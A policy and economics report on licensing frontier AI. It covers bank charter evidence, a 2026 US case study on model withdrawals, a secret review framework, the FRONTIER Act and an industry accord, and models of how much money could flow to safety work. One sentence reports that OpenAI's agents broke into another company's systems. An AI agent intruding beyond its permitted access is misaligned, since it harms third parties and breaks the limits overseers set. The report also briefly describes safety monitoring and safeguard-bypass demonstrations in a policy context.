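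A training licence would likewise be worth less if it capped the computing power each holder could use. Firms would therefore waste less on competing for it, but its holder would also have less to lose by taking a dangerous shortcut.

### Banks with valuable charters

Banks are the main test of whether a valuable licence makes its holder more careful. A bank's licence is called a charter. American banks have a particular temptation to take risks because the government insures their deposits, and for decades it charged every bank the same rate for this insurance, however risky the bank's loans were.

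Suppose a bank has $5 million of its owners' money and $95 million in insured deposits. It could make an investment with an equal chance of gaining $20 million or losing $25 million. The investment loses money on average, but the owners can expect to gain $7.5 million because they can lose only their $5 million and the insurer pays the rest. If they would also lose a charter worth more than $15 million when the bank failed, they would do better to refuse the investment.

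*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) used this idea to explain why deposit insurance had worked well for most of fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley's hypothesis was that growing competition had made charters less valuable, so banks made riskier investments and held less capital (money from their owners). A 1988 version of the paper tested this on 85 large banking groups from 1970 to 1986 and found support for it, since banks' risk rose as charter values fell. But inflation and interest rates also changed a great deal in those years, so it is hard to be sure that competition was the cause.

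*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) provides stronger causal evidence, from nineteenth-century American banks. A new bank in a town of more than 6,000 people needed twice as much capital as one in a town just below that size, which made it harder to open a bank in the larger town. Towns close to the limit were otherwise similar. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but banks also took more risks and were more likely to default. Federal deposit insurance did not yet exist, so competition can increase risk-taking even without it.

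The evidence is weaker for modern banks. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) covers the years 1986 to 2003. Valuable charters clearly restrained banks' risk-taking at first, but less clearly later, even though the average charter had become more valuable. Furlong and Kwan think this happened because banks held more capital by then and supervisors and investors made risk more expensive. The example above shows why capital matters. If the owners had $25 million of their own money in the bank, they would bear the whole loss and refuse the investment even if the charter were worth nothing.

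De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, goes further and rejects the hypothesis for American banking groups between 1995 and 2023. Banks with a higher franchise value had less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. De Nicolò also found that government guarantees and the power to set prices both raised a bank's measured franchise value, which may partly explain the result. If investors value a bank highly because they expect the government to rescue it, a high value does not mean that its owners have much to lose. An AI company that the government depended on too much to shut down would be in a similar position.

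De Nicolò also found that banks with higher rents had higher operating costs. Rent can therefore be lost to inefficiency after a licence is awarded, as well as to lobbying beforehand. This weakens the case that AI licensees would spend their extra profit on safety.

A valuable franchise still gives a bank a reason to be careful, though. Gabriel, Li and Uppal (2025) used confidential data on individual loans to study what happened when interest rates rose unexpectedly. A rate rise is worth more to banks that can keep paying depositors low interest, and these banks cut their risk-taking more than others did. The study compares banks lending to the same borrower at the same time, so differences in their customers don't explain the result. De Nicolò's finding is about which banks are riskier overall, which depends on many other things too. Both results can hold if a rise in franchise value makes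 a bank more careful but banks with high franchise values are riskier for other reasons.

This modestly supports the idea that a valuable AI licence would encourage caution. It also suggests an alternative to scarce licences. If capital can replace charter value, a regulator could require each developer to deposit a large sum and forfeit it after a serious violation. A $5 billion deposit would give a developer as much to lose as $5 billion in future rent, without excluding any rival that could raise the money.

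### Which industry is most like frontier AI

| Licence | Firms competing | Stakes | Harm to outsiders from a careless holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | Many | Licences worth about 5% of national income in India and 15% in Turkey | Little |
| New York casinos | Eight for three licences | At least $1 billion in fees and investment per winner | Some, mostly local |
| Hospitals | Many, but few in each area | From one scanner to a whole hospital | Some, though mostly to its own patients |
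| Banks | Many, including 85 large groups in Keeley's sample | All of a bank's future profits | Large if failures spread |
| Frontier AI | Five to ten in the United States | Hundreds of millions or billions of dollars per system | Possibly catastrophic |

The casino award is the closest match to frontier AI licensing in the number of firms and the size of the stakes. Banking is the closest in the harm one firm's risks can do to others, though even a financial crisis is less severe than the worst outcomes people fear from AI. None of the four industries has both a handful of applicants and a serious danger to the public.

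AI developers would also be harder to supervise than casinos or banks. An inspector can see whether Hard Rock has built what it promised, and a bank's bad loans eventually appear in its accounts. A bank that runs out of money can't keep its charter for long, so its owners face a penalty that depends little on the regulator's willingness to act. A developer that skipped its security tests could stay profitable for years, and would lose its licence only if someone found out and the regulator acted.

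## Case report: government approval of AI models in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third, although no US law required a licence to train or release such models. Officials then wrote secret rules for reviewing new models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump orders officials to design a voluntary review of frontier models |
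| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models |
| 8 July | News breaks that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release |
| 23 July | Six members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act |
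| 4 August | The White House shows companies its review framework but doesn't publish it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord |

### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about hacking. It told officials to set a classified threshold for cyber capabilities and lets the head of the National Security Agency decide which models exceed it. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they would help officials choose. The order says that nothing in its section on this scheme authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also says the scheme stops short of formal licensing, and warns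 that it will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to the two models, even a foreign employee working in the United States (law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

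Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration it had seen uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

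The legal basis was new. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require such a review. One department could therefore act alone against a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use.

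The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had been offline for 19 days, while selected American organisations had regained access to Mythos on 26 June.

The government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June but released it only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch 12 days later.

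### Licensing without a quota

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat a request as optional. Lee reached the same conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), before GPT-5.6 was cleared, and took OpenAI's delay as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. The critics differ politically, since the Center is a left-leaning think tank and Adam Thierer, who also calls the arrangement "de facto licensing", is at R Street, a free-market one.

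The term "licence" fits what happened in June and July fairly well. A developer could not sell its best model until officials agreed, which is the main function of a licence. But the system differs from a capped training licence in two ways. It applies to release, so Anthropic and OpenAI had already paid to train the models when the government stepped in. It also does not limit the number of approvals, so clearing GPT-5.6 did not use up a place that Anthropic or Google might have wanted.

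The government did limit the number of customers. Before the general release, only organisations on an approved list could use GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5, and the list for Mythos consisted of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable to banks and software companies, especially if their competitors have to wait, so they have a reason to lobby for a place on the list. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, officials could even give one political party early access and refuse the other.

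### What a delay is worth

When officials can delay a model but rarely refuse one permanently, developers mainly compete over how long approval takes. Suppose a new model earns its developer $10 million a day in profit. Fable's 19 days offline would then have cost Anthropic up to $190 million, and GPT-5.6's 12-day delay would have cost OpenAI up to $120 million. The losses would be smaller if some customers waited and spent the money later. A developer facing a 30-day review would pay up to $200 million to shorten it to ten days. It could also gain if officials delayed a rival's model.

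Mayer Brown reports that the June letter came after an American company warned senior officials about a way around the safeguards. A competitor would have had a commercial motive to give such a warning, but a customer worried about its own security would also have had a good reason. A regulator needs to hear such warnings, but it also needs to check them quickly, because a false one could cost the accused developer millions of dollars a day.

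Only part of Anthropic's spending is known. Three days after the letter, its senior technical staff went to Washington to meet Commerce officials. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several outside organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. This testing was useful safety work, but it did not prevent the withdrawal. If developers conclude that good relations with officials protect them better than testing does, they will move money from testing to building those relations. This single case is weak evidence that they have done so.

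The episode is even less informative about how many firms would apply for a license. Only 26 days passed between the letter and the clearance of GPT-5.6, far too few for a new company to build a frontier model in response. Officials also didn't have to choose between qualified developers, since both eventually got what they wanted. The effect on prices is just as hard to measure, because Anthropic's older models and its rivals' products stayed on sale throughout.

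The episode shows that a government can create the uncertainty of a licensing system within days and without a statute. Developers then have to spend money guessing what will satisfy officials, when they could spend it on meeting a standard if one were published.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework in early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The public knows about it only through leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit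 a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies review it.

During the review, the developer's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model. This could matter more than the delay in sales, because a later launch need not slow a lab's research, but losing full use of its best model for a month probably would. In Gan's model of racing labs, a lab that finishes a month late loses a few per cent of its expected payoff.

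Companies that make open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework, and they disagree about whether this helps them. Avoiding the review might let them catch up, but customers may prefer a government-approved model, and some of these companies don't know whether they could submit one for review. The exemption would also cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy itself favours the large companies that have read the rules. A developer that knows what reviewers look for can fix problems before it submits a model. One that doesn't may fail and need a second 30-day review, which would cost it $300 million at $10 million a day. Publishing the rules would remove most of this advantage, though the government could reasonably keep the test questions secret.

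In September, a coalition of groups from left and right called for the public release of the White House AI framework, arguing that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

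### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
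|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register and pay a fee |
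| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

The registration rule comes closest to a training licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials have no grounds under the bill for refusing one. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which would be a minor expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions a year on AI. The fee only has to cover the cost of running the register, so it would neither keep out qualified firms nor capture much rent.

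The government could still stop a particular model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The government could not use any other federal power on these grounds. A repeat of the June letter would therefore need written reasons and conditions for lifting the restriction. This would shift developers' incentives from pleasing officials toward gathering evidence that a judge would accept.

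### How a shortage of assessors could ration approvals

The assessors are private organisations that must be independent of the AI industry and hold a government licence. They judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate for its models as a whole, including those it uses only internally. The bill does not require developers to wait for their approval before releasing a model, so a shortage of assessors would not automatically keep models off the market.

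It could still put some developers in breach of the law. Suppose six developers qualify as very large and each needs two reports a year, but the licensed assessors can produce only eight a year. Two developers would have no assessor. Each could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order them to comply. A developer would be willing to pay an assessor nearly $365 million a year to be assessed.

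Most of such a fee would be a transfer to the assessor, and high fees would attract new assessors if licences were easy to get. The independence requirement makes them harder to get, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The government must also revoke an assessor's licence in certain cases, for example if the assessor approved models that turn out to lack adequate safeguards and did not warn of the problem. Its other clients would then all need a new assessor at once. But assessors could subcontract specialised work, and the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which should make the business more attractive.

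The deadline for hiring an assessor only partly allows for a shortage of assessors. It falls a year after the government licenses the first assessor "with capacity to accept an engagement", so a single assessor with room for one client would set the deadline for every very large developer.

The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many assessors there were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out of the market. The first report would be due 12 months after the bill became law. If the government licensed the first assessor in month 9, developers would have to hire one by month 21, so Congress could learn of a shortage nine months before that deadline. The office could recommend changes but not make them.

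A small amendment requiring an assessor's approval for every release would turn this shortage of assessors into a cap on releases. If six developers each wanted to release four models a year, they would need 24 approvals, but four teams of assessors that each took three months per model could approve only 16. Developers would compete for the 16 places, and a company with a long-term contract with an assessor could keep its rivals waiting.

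There could also be too few government reviewers. The federal centre that tests AI models has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Independent en Español. If a thorough review cost $1 million, the whole budget would pay for ten a year, and if developers had to wait for a review before release, an eleventh model would not be released that year.

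OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which would improve reviews and also suit a company that wants fast approvals. Private assessors have a funding advantage because their income grows with the number of developers that need them, while an agency has to wait for Congress to increase its budget. But that income comes from the companies they assess, which is why the bill needs such strict rules on independence.

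### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the president now calls "super intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the whole process.

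None of this limits how many companies may train frontier models or how fast they may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the signatories, had called for AI development to slow down. A company that slowed down alone would still fall behind the other five, because the accord does not commit them to slow down too.

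The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to adopt minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. If they meet the first deadline, six of the world's largest AI developers will be looking for qualified auditors in the same month.

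The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards, which the accord suggests Congress might one day turn into law. The signatories know more than anyone else about what works, but they would also have an interest in standards that suit companies of their size, such as a requirement to keep a large permanent testing team, which a start-up couldn't afford. Smaller developers aren't included in these meetings, so Congress would do well to consult them before adopting any of the standards.

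### Lobbying and political spending

AI companies already spend a good deal on politics. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying filings, counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before.

Political committees have raised more. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

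These sums cannot be attributed to competition for licences, because there were no training licences to compete for and all of the money was raised or spent before the June letter. The filings list a company's total lobbying costs and the subjects it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each subject. Meta also lobbies on privacy, competition law and children's safety, and would do so even if nobody had proposed licensing AI.

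The figures are more useful as a baseline. If Congress introduced a cap and lobbying then rose several-fold at companies close to the limit, but not at other technology companies, that would be fairly good evidence of rent-seeking. The figures total about $177 million, less than 1 per cent of the $23.5 billion that ten applicants would spend in the running example. Even after such a rise, lobbying would probably be a small part of what developers spent trying to win licences, since they could also hire former officials, commission studies or build data centres early.

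### China's compulsory registration

China has required approval since August 2023, though it calls the process registration. Companies must register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. The rule covers most chatbots. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

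The rules set no maximum number of approvals, so on paper this is uncapped licensing, and compulsory approval hasn't limited the market to a handful of firms. Many of the conditions are measurable. For example, a 2024 technical standard requires a service to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

But most of the registered services are far cheaper to build than a frontier model, so their number is a poor guide to how many firms would seek a frontier licence. Officials also judge political content, so they can delay a company for reasons that have little to do with safety. And the rules exempt developers that do not serve the Chinese public, so these developers can train a model of any size without registering it.

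## Spending data: could the money fund safety work?

In the running example, ten applicants spend $23.5 billion competing for three licences, which is more than twelve times what charities expect to give to AI safety in 2026. If the regulator could avoid the contest, most of the money saved would probably never reach a safety team, although the sum would look large enough to transform the field.

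### What companies, charities and governments spend

Companies' own spending is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks its use of computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, and that the share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI.

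Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If six per cent of that went to safety research, the total would be about $360 million, or roughly $700 million a year. This rough figure could be too high, because internal use isn't all research and the six per cent comes from one week, which may not be typical. It could also be too low, because Anthropic classed work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. The estimate also leaves out researchers' pay, and some safety research relies more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's filing for investors gives no total for safety research, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion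 valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes.

OpenAI's best-known figure is the roughly 20 per cent that it says new safety monitoring adds to its use of computing power (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 per cent is relative to the computing being monitored, and is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or staff. OpenAI uses the extra computing for detectors and AI agents that look for bad behaviour while a model runs, which is useful protection but not research into why models misbehave.

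Charities publish more spending data. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, plans to spend on catastrophic risks. The grants it had made public by November came to roughly $530 million. Another $250 million of the 2026 total is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its AI grants. The totals count some money twice when one funder gives through another.

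The British government spends more than any other on testing frontier models. Its AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year (Mint's *AI oversight*), and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The £120 million is part of an "AI security" package of more than £415 million, but techUK's *Budget Bytes* shows that £165 million of the package is for biosecurity and £130 million is for defending computer networks. The institute also runs a fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for some 60 projects (the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

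| Spender | Amount | How firm the figure is | What "safety" includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly $700 million a year | Estimated from one week's share | Computing for work that is mainly about safety, without staff |
| OpenAI | 20% extra on monitored computing | Company estimate | Monitoring |
| Charities, 2025 | $570 million | Partly estimated, with some double counting | Research, policy, training and some other catastrophic risks |
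| Charities, 2026 | $1.85 billion | Mostly plans | The same |
| British institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised | Government budget | Testing and research |
| American federal centre | $10 million a year | Government budget | Mostly testing |

Donated model credits can cost a company much less than their stated value. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in model credits and access for the British biosecurity work. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, credits worth £200 million at list price would cost about £30 million to provide, although a company short of chips would also lose some sales.

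### What ending the contest would free up

Suppose the regulator replaces a hearing with a closed lottery, which saves the ten applicants $23.5 billion. Part of that money, such as the extra pay for scarce specialists, would only have been a transfer. The rest would have paid for labour and equipment that can now be used for something else.

Much of that labour could not do safety work. A lawyer who drafts licence applications can't research why a model deceives its users. An engineer who ran security demonstrations for the regulator could easily move to a safety team, and the computers used for those demonstrations could run safety experiments. Cash is more flexible, but it can fund safety work only if the necessary people and equipment are available.

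Small safety projects can clearly absorb more money. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications to a 2026 grant round, but the round's $1 million paid for only 33. It is much less certain that the field could absorb billions. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, and doubling their budgets would partly raise their salaries, which is another transfer. Spending on computing power may help, because AI agents can now do some of the research, but money saved today would buy little computing power right away, since Anthropic says it orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

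The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that firms would choose to spend the saving on safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities early in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Each applicant in the example saves $2.35 billion, which would add less than 2 per cent to Anthropic's reserves. A company that rich has presumably already funded the safety projects it considers worth the cost, so a little more cash shouldn't lead it to fund others. A start-up short of capital might behave differently.

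When Anthropic does safety work, it mainly gives up other uses of the same chips, and saving money on lawyers doesn't change that trade-off. In its filing, the company acknowledges that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Customers also want more computing power than Anthropic has, and each dollar it spends on serving them brings in almost $7 of revenue on average.

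Competition can also pull resources away from work that doesn't pay quickly. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that, according to current and former employees, OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. They said researchers who did not work on language models often asked for computing power and got too little or none. OpenAI's chief research officer replied that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. Safety teams compete for the same chips, though the dispute was not specifically about safety.

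Voluntary industry funding is small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, set up a safety fund of a little over $10 million in 2023. Manifund reports that the fund made no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

Companies spend heavily when they see a danger to themselves. OpenAI introduced its expensive monitoring and paused some training soon after its agents broke into another company's systems. It already had the money before the break-in, which suggests that a firm's safety spending depends more on how it sees the risk than on how much cash it has.

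### How much of the $23.5 billion would reach safety

These three conditions combine into a simple formula. If a share t of the contest spending is transfers, a share d of the rest could do safety work, and firms choose to spend a share s of that on safety, the gain is:

Safety funding = $23.5 billion × (1 − t) × d × s

Suppose 20 per cent of the money is transfers, which leaves $18.8 billion, and half of the rest could be used for safety work, which leaves $9.4 billion. If firms divide this money as Anthropic divides its research computing, 6 per cent, or about $560 million, goes to safety. The first two shares are guesses. The table changes one assumption at a time.

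| Assumption changed | New safety funding ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 560 |
| No transfers | 710 |
| Half is transfers | 350 |
| A quarter of the rest could do safety work | 280 |
| Four-fifths of the rest could do safety work | 900 |
| Firms choose to spend 1% on safety | 90 |
| Firms choose to spend a third on safety | 3,100 |
| Firms must spend all of it on safety | 9,400 |

The result depends mostly on what firms choose or have to do, which can change it from $90 million to $3.1 billion. Plausible changes to the other two assumptions change it by a factor of about two. The money would also arrive only once per licensing round. If licences last ten years, $560 million works out to $56 million a year, less than Britain's institute already spends.

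The $23.5 billion is also a saving only in comparison with a worse award rule. Without a cap, firms would have no licences to compete for and would never have spent it. The new money that a cap creates is the $30 billion in rent, most of which comes from customers who pay higher prices.

### Making firms or customers pay

An auction would raise $27 billion for the government in the running example. If the government earmarked all of it for safety and spent it over ten years, safety work would get $2.7 billion a year, more than charities plan to give in 2026. Earmarked money doesn't always add to total spending, because a finance ministry can cut the existing safety budget in response. The United States could cut only the $10 million a year that its federal centre now receives, so almost all of the auction money would be new. Britain has a larger safety budget that it could cut. In both countries,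 the money would run out unless the government held auctions regularly.

A government could raise this kind of money without a cap by putting a levy on computing spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the equipment. A 1 per cent levy on that would raise about $1 billion a year from one company. Customers would pay for part of it, but no qualified developer would have to leave the market. The economist Charles Jones has also raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

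*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a regulator that helps rival labs share computing power and data, and charges them a fee equal to the expected harm from developing AI faster. The fees pay for alignment research, but some of that research also makes models more capable. Each dollar adds α(1 − ρ) to the speed of safety learning and κρ to the speed of AI progress, where ρ is the degree to which the funded work overlaps with capability research, and α and κ measure how strongly the money affects each. When ρ is large, each extra sharing deal does more harm than good. A regulator would therefore have to choose projects carefully, and it may not be able to tell in advance which ones will help capability.

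User fees are better suited to paying the regulator than to funding research. Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their applications since 1992, and the agency agreed to targets for faster decisions in return. If an AI regulator charged $10 million for each of the five to twenty American frontier training runs a year, it would collect $50 million to $200 million, at least five times the federal centre's present budget. To discourage Congress from replacing its own funding with fees, the drug law stops the agency from collecting them if Congress cuts that funding below a set minimum. Congress could easily write a similar rule for AI. However, a regulator that depends on companies' fees may become too eager to approve their models quickly.

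The regulator could act on firms directly by making a minimum safety share a condition of the licence. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Applied only to research computing, this would raise Anthropic's safety spending from roughly $700 million to $4 billion a year. That one-year increase would be almost six times the safety spending that the contest example produces in a whole licensing round. The regulator could impose the same condition on every developer in an uncapped system.

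A licence condition that reserves a share of computing power for safety work should refer to the company's current computing power, as the one-third proposal refers to current budgets. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, a fifth of the original stock would be only about 1 per cent of the total two years later.

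A legal minimum share for safety work would add to spending only if firms couldn't meet it by relabelling work they already do. Suppose 10 per cent of a lab's research computing helps safety and capability equally. Anthropic counts such work as capability work, but a lab facing a legal minimum would count it as safety work and could report 16 per cent instead of 6 without changing its research. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company, which would make relabelling harder. Charities might also give less once labs had to spend more, so part of the labs' new spending could replace charitable funding.

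Requiring a minimum level of safety would avoid some of this, because a firm couldn't meet it by relabelling. In Tsoy's model of ordinary accidents, such a minimum leads firms to invest more, but a strict one lowers profits and may drive the AI model's provider out of the market. A minimum also shares a difficulty with a safety-scored award, because both require a reliable measure of safety.

Subsidies tend to pay for work that firms would have done anyway. Suppose a lab spends $700 million a year on safety, and the government offers to pay half of all its safety costs. If the lab then raises its spending to $900 million, the government pays $450 million for $200 million of extra work. Paying only for increases would be cheaper, but it would give labs an incentive to cut their spending just before the scheme began.

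Grants to universities and charities are more likely to lead to extra safety work, because researchers there rarely have other funding. The same is true of prizes for safety work that labs don't yet do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, offers $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised safety inspections between rival labs. The prize is small for companies with tens of billions of dollars in the bank, but an inspection needn't cost much.

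### How far money alone lowers the risk

Gan's model of racing labs gives some idea of what could happen if labs had to use a set share of their computing power for safety. In the main version, three labs each use 50 per cent of their computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and the rest for customers. The 5 per cent is close to Anthropic's actual figure of about 4 per cent of all its computing, or 6 per cent of its research computing.

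The model assumes that half of the normal progress on safety would happen without any dedicated computing power, and that the other half has diminishing returns. If a lab spends a share s of its computing power on safety, it learns at this speed, compared with the speed at 5 per cent:

½ + ½ √(s/5%)

Spending five times as much therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe for several required shares. The last column shows what happens if the labs also follow a common rule on the speed of capability research.

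| Required safety share | Speed of safety learning | Share that racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the share to 25 per cent lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, which would be a very large benefit if the model were right. But the risk is still 13 times as high as it would be if the labs also coordinated their speed, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because labs respond to safer conditions by racing harder. At 25 per cent, they put all their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers. No real company would go that far, and the labs in the model do so only because they earn no income from customers during the race.

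Like Gan's other results, these percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the square root and the even split in the learning formula rather than measuring them. A required share would do more if safety research responded more strongly to money, and less if most of the spending were relabelled capability work.

The comparison with a common rule also somewhat understates what spending can do, because the rule achieves the lowest risks only by delaying the labs for several years. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule reduces the risk to 47 per cent. A 25 per cent safety share achieves most of that reduction, bringing the risk to 53.6 per cent.

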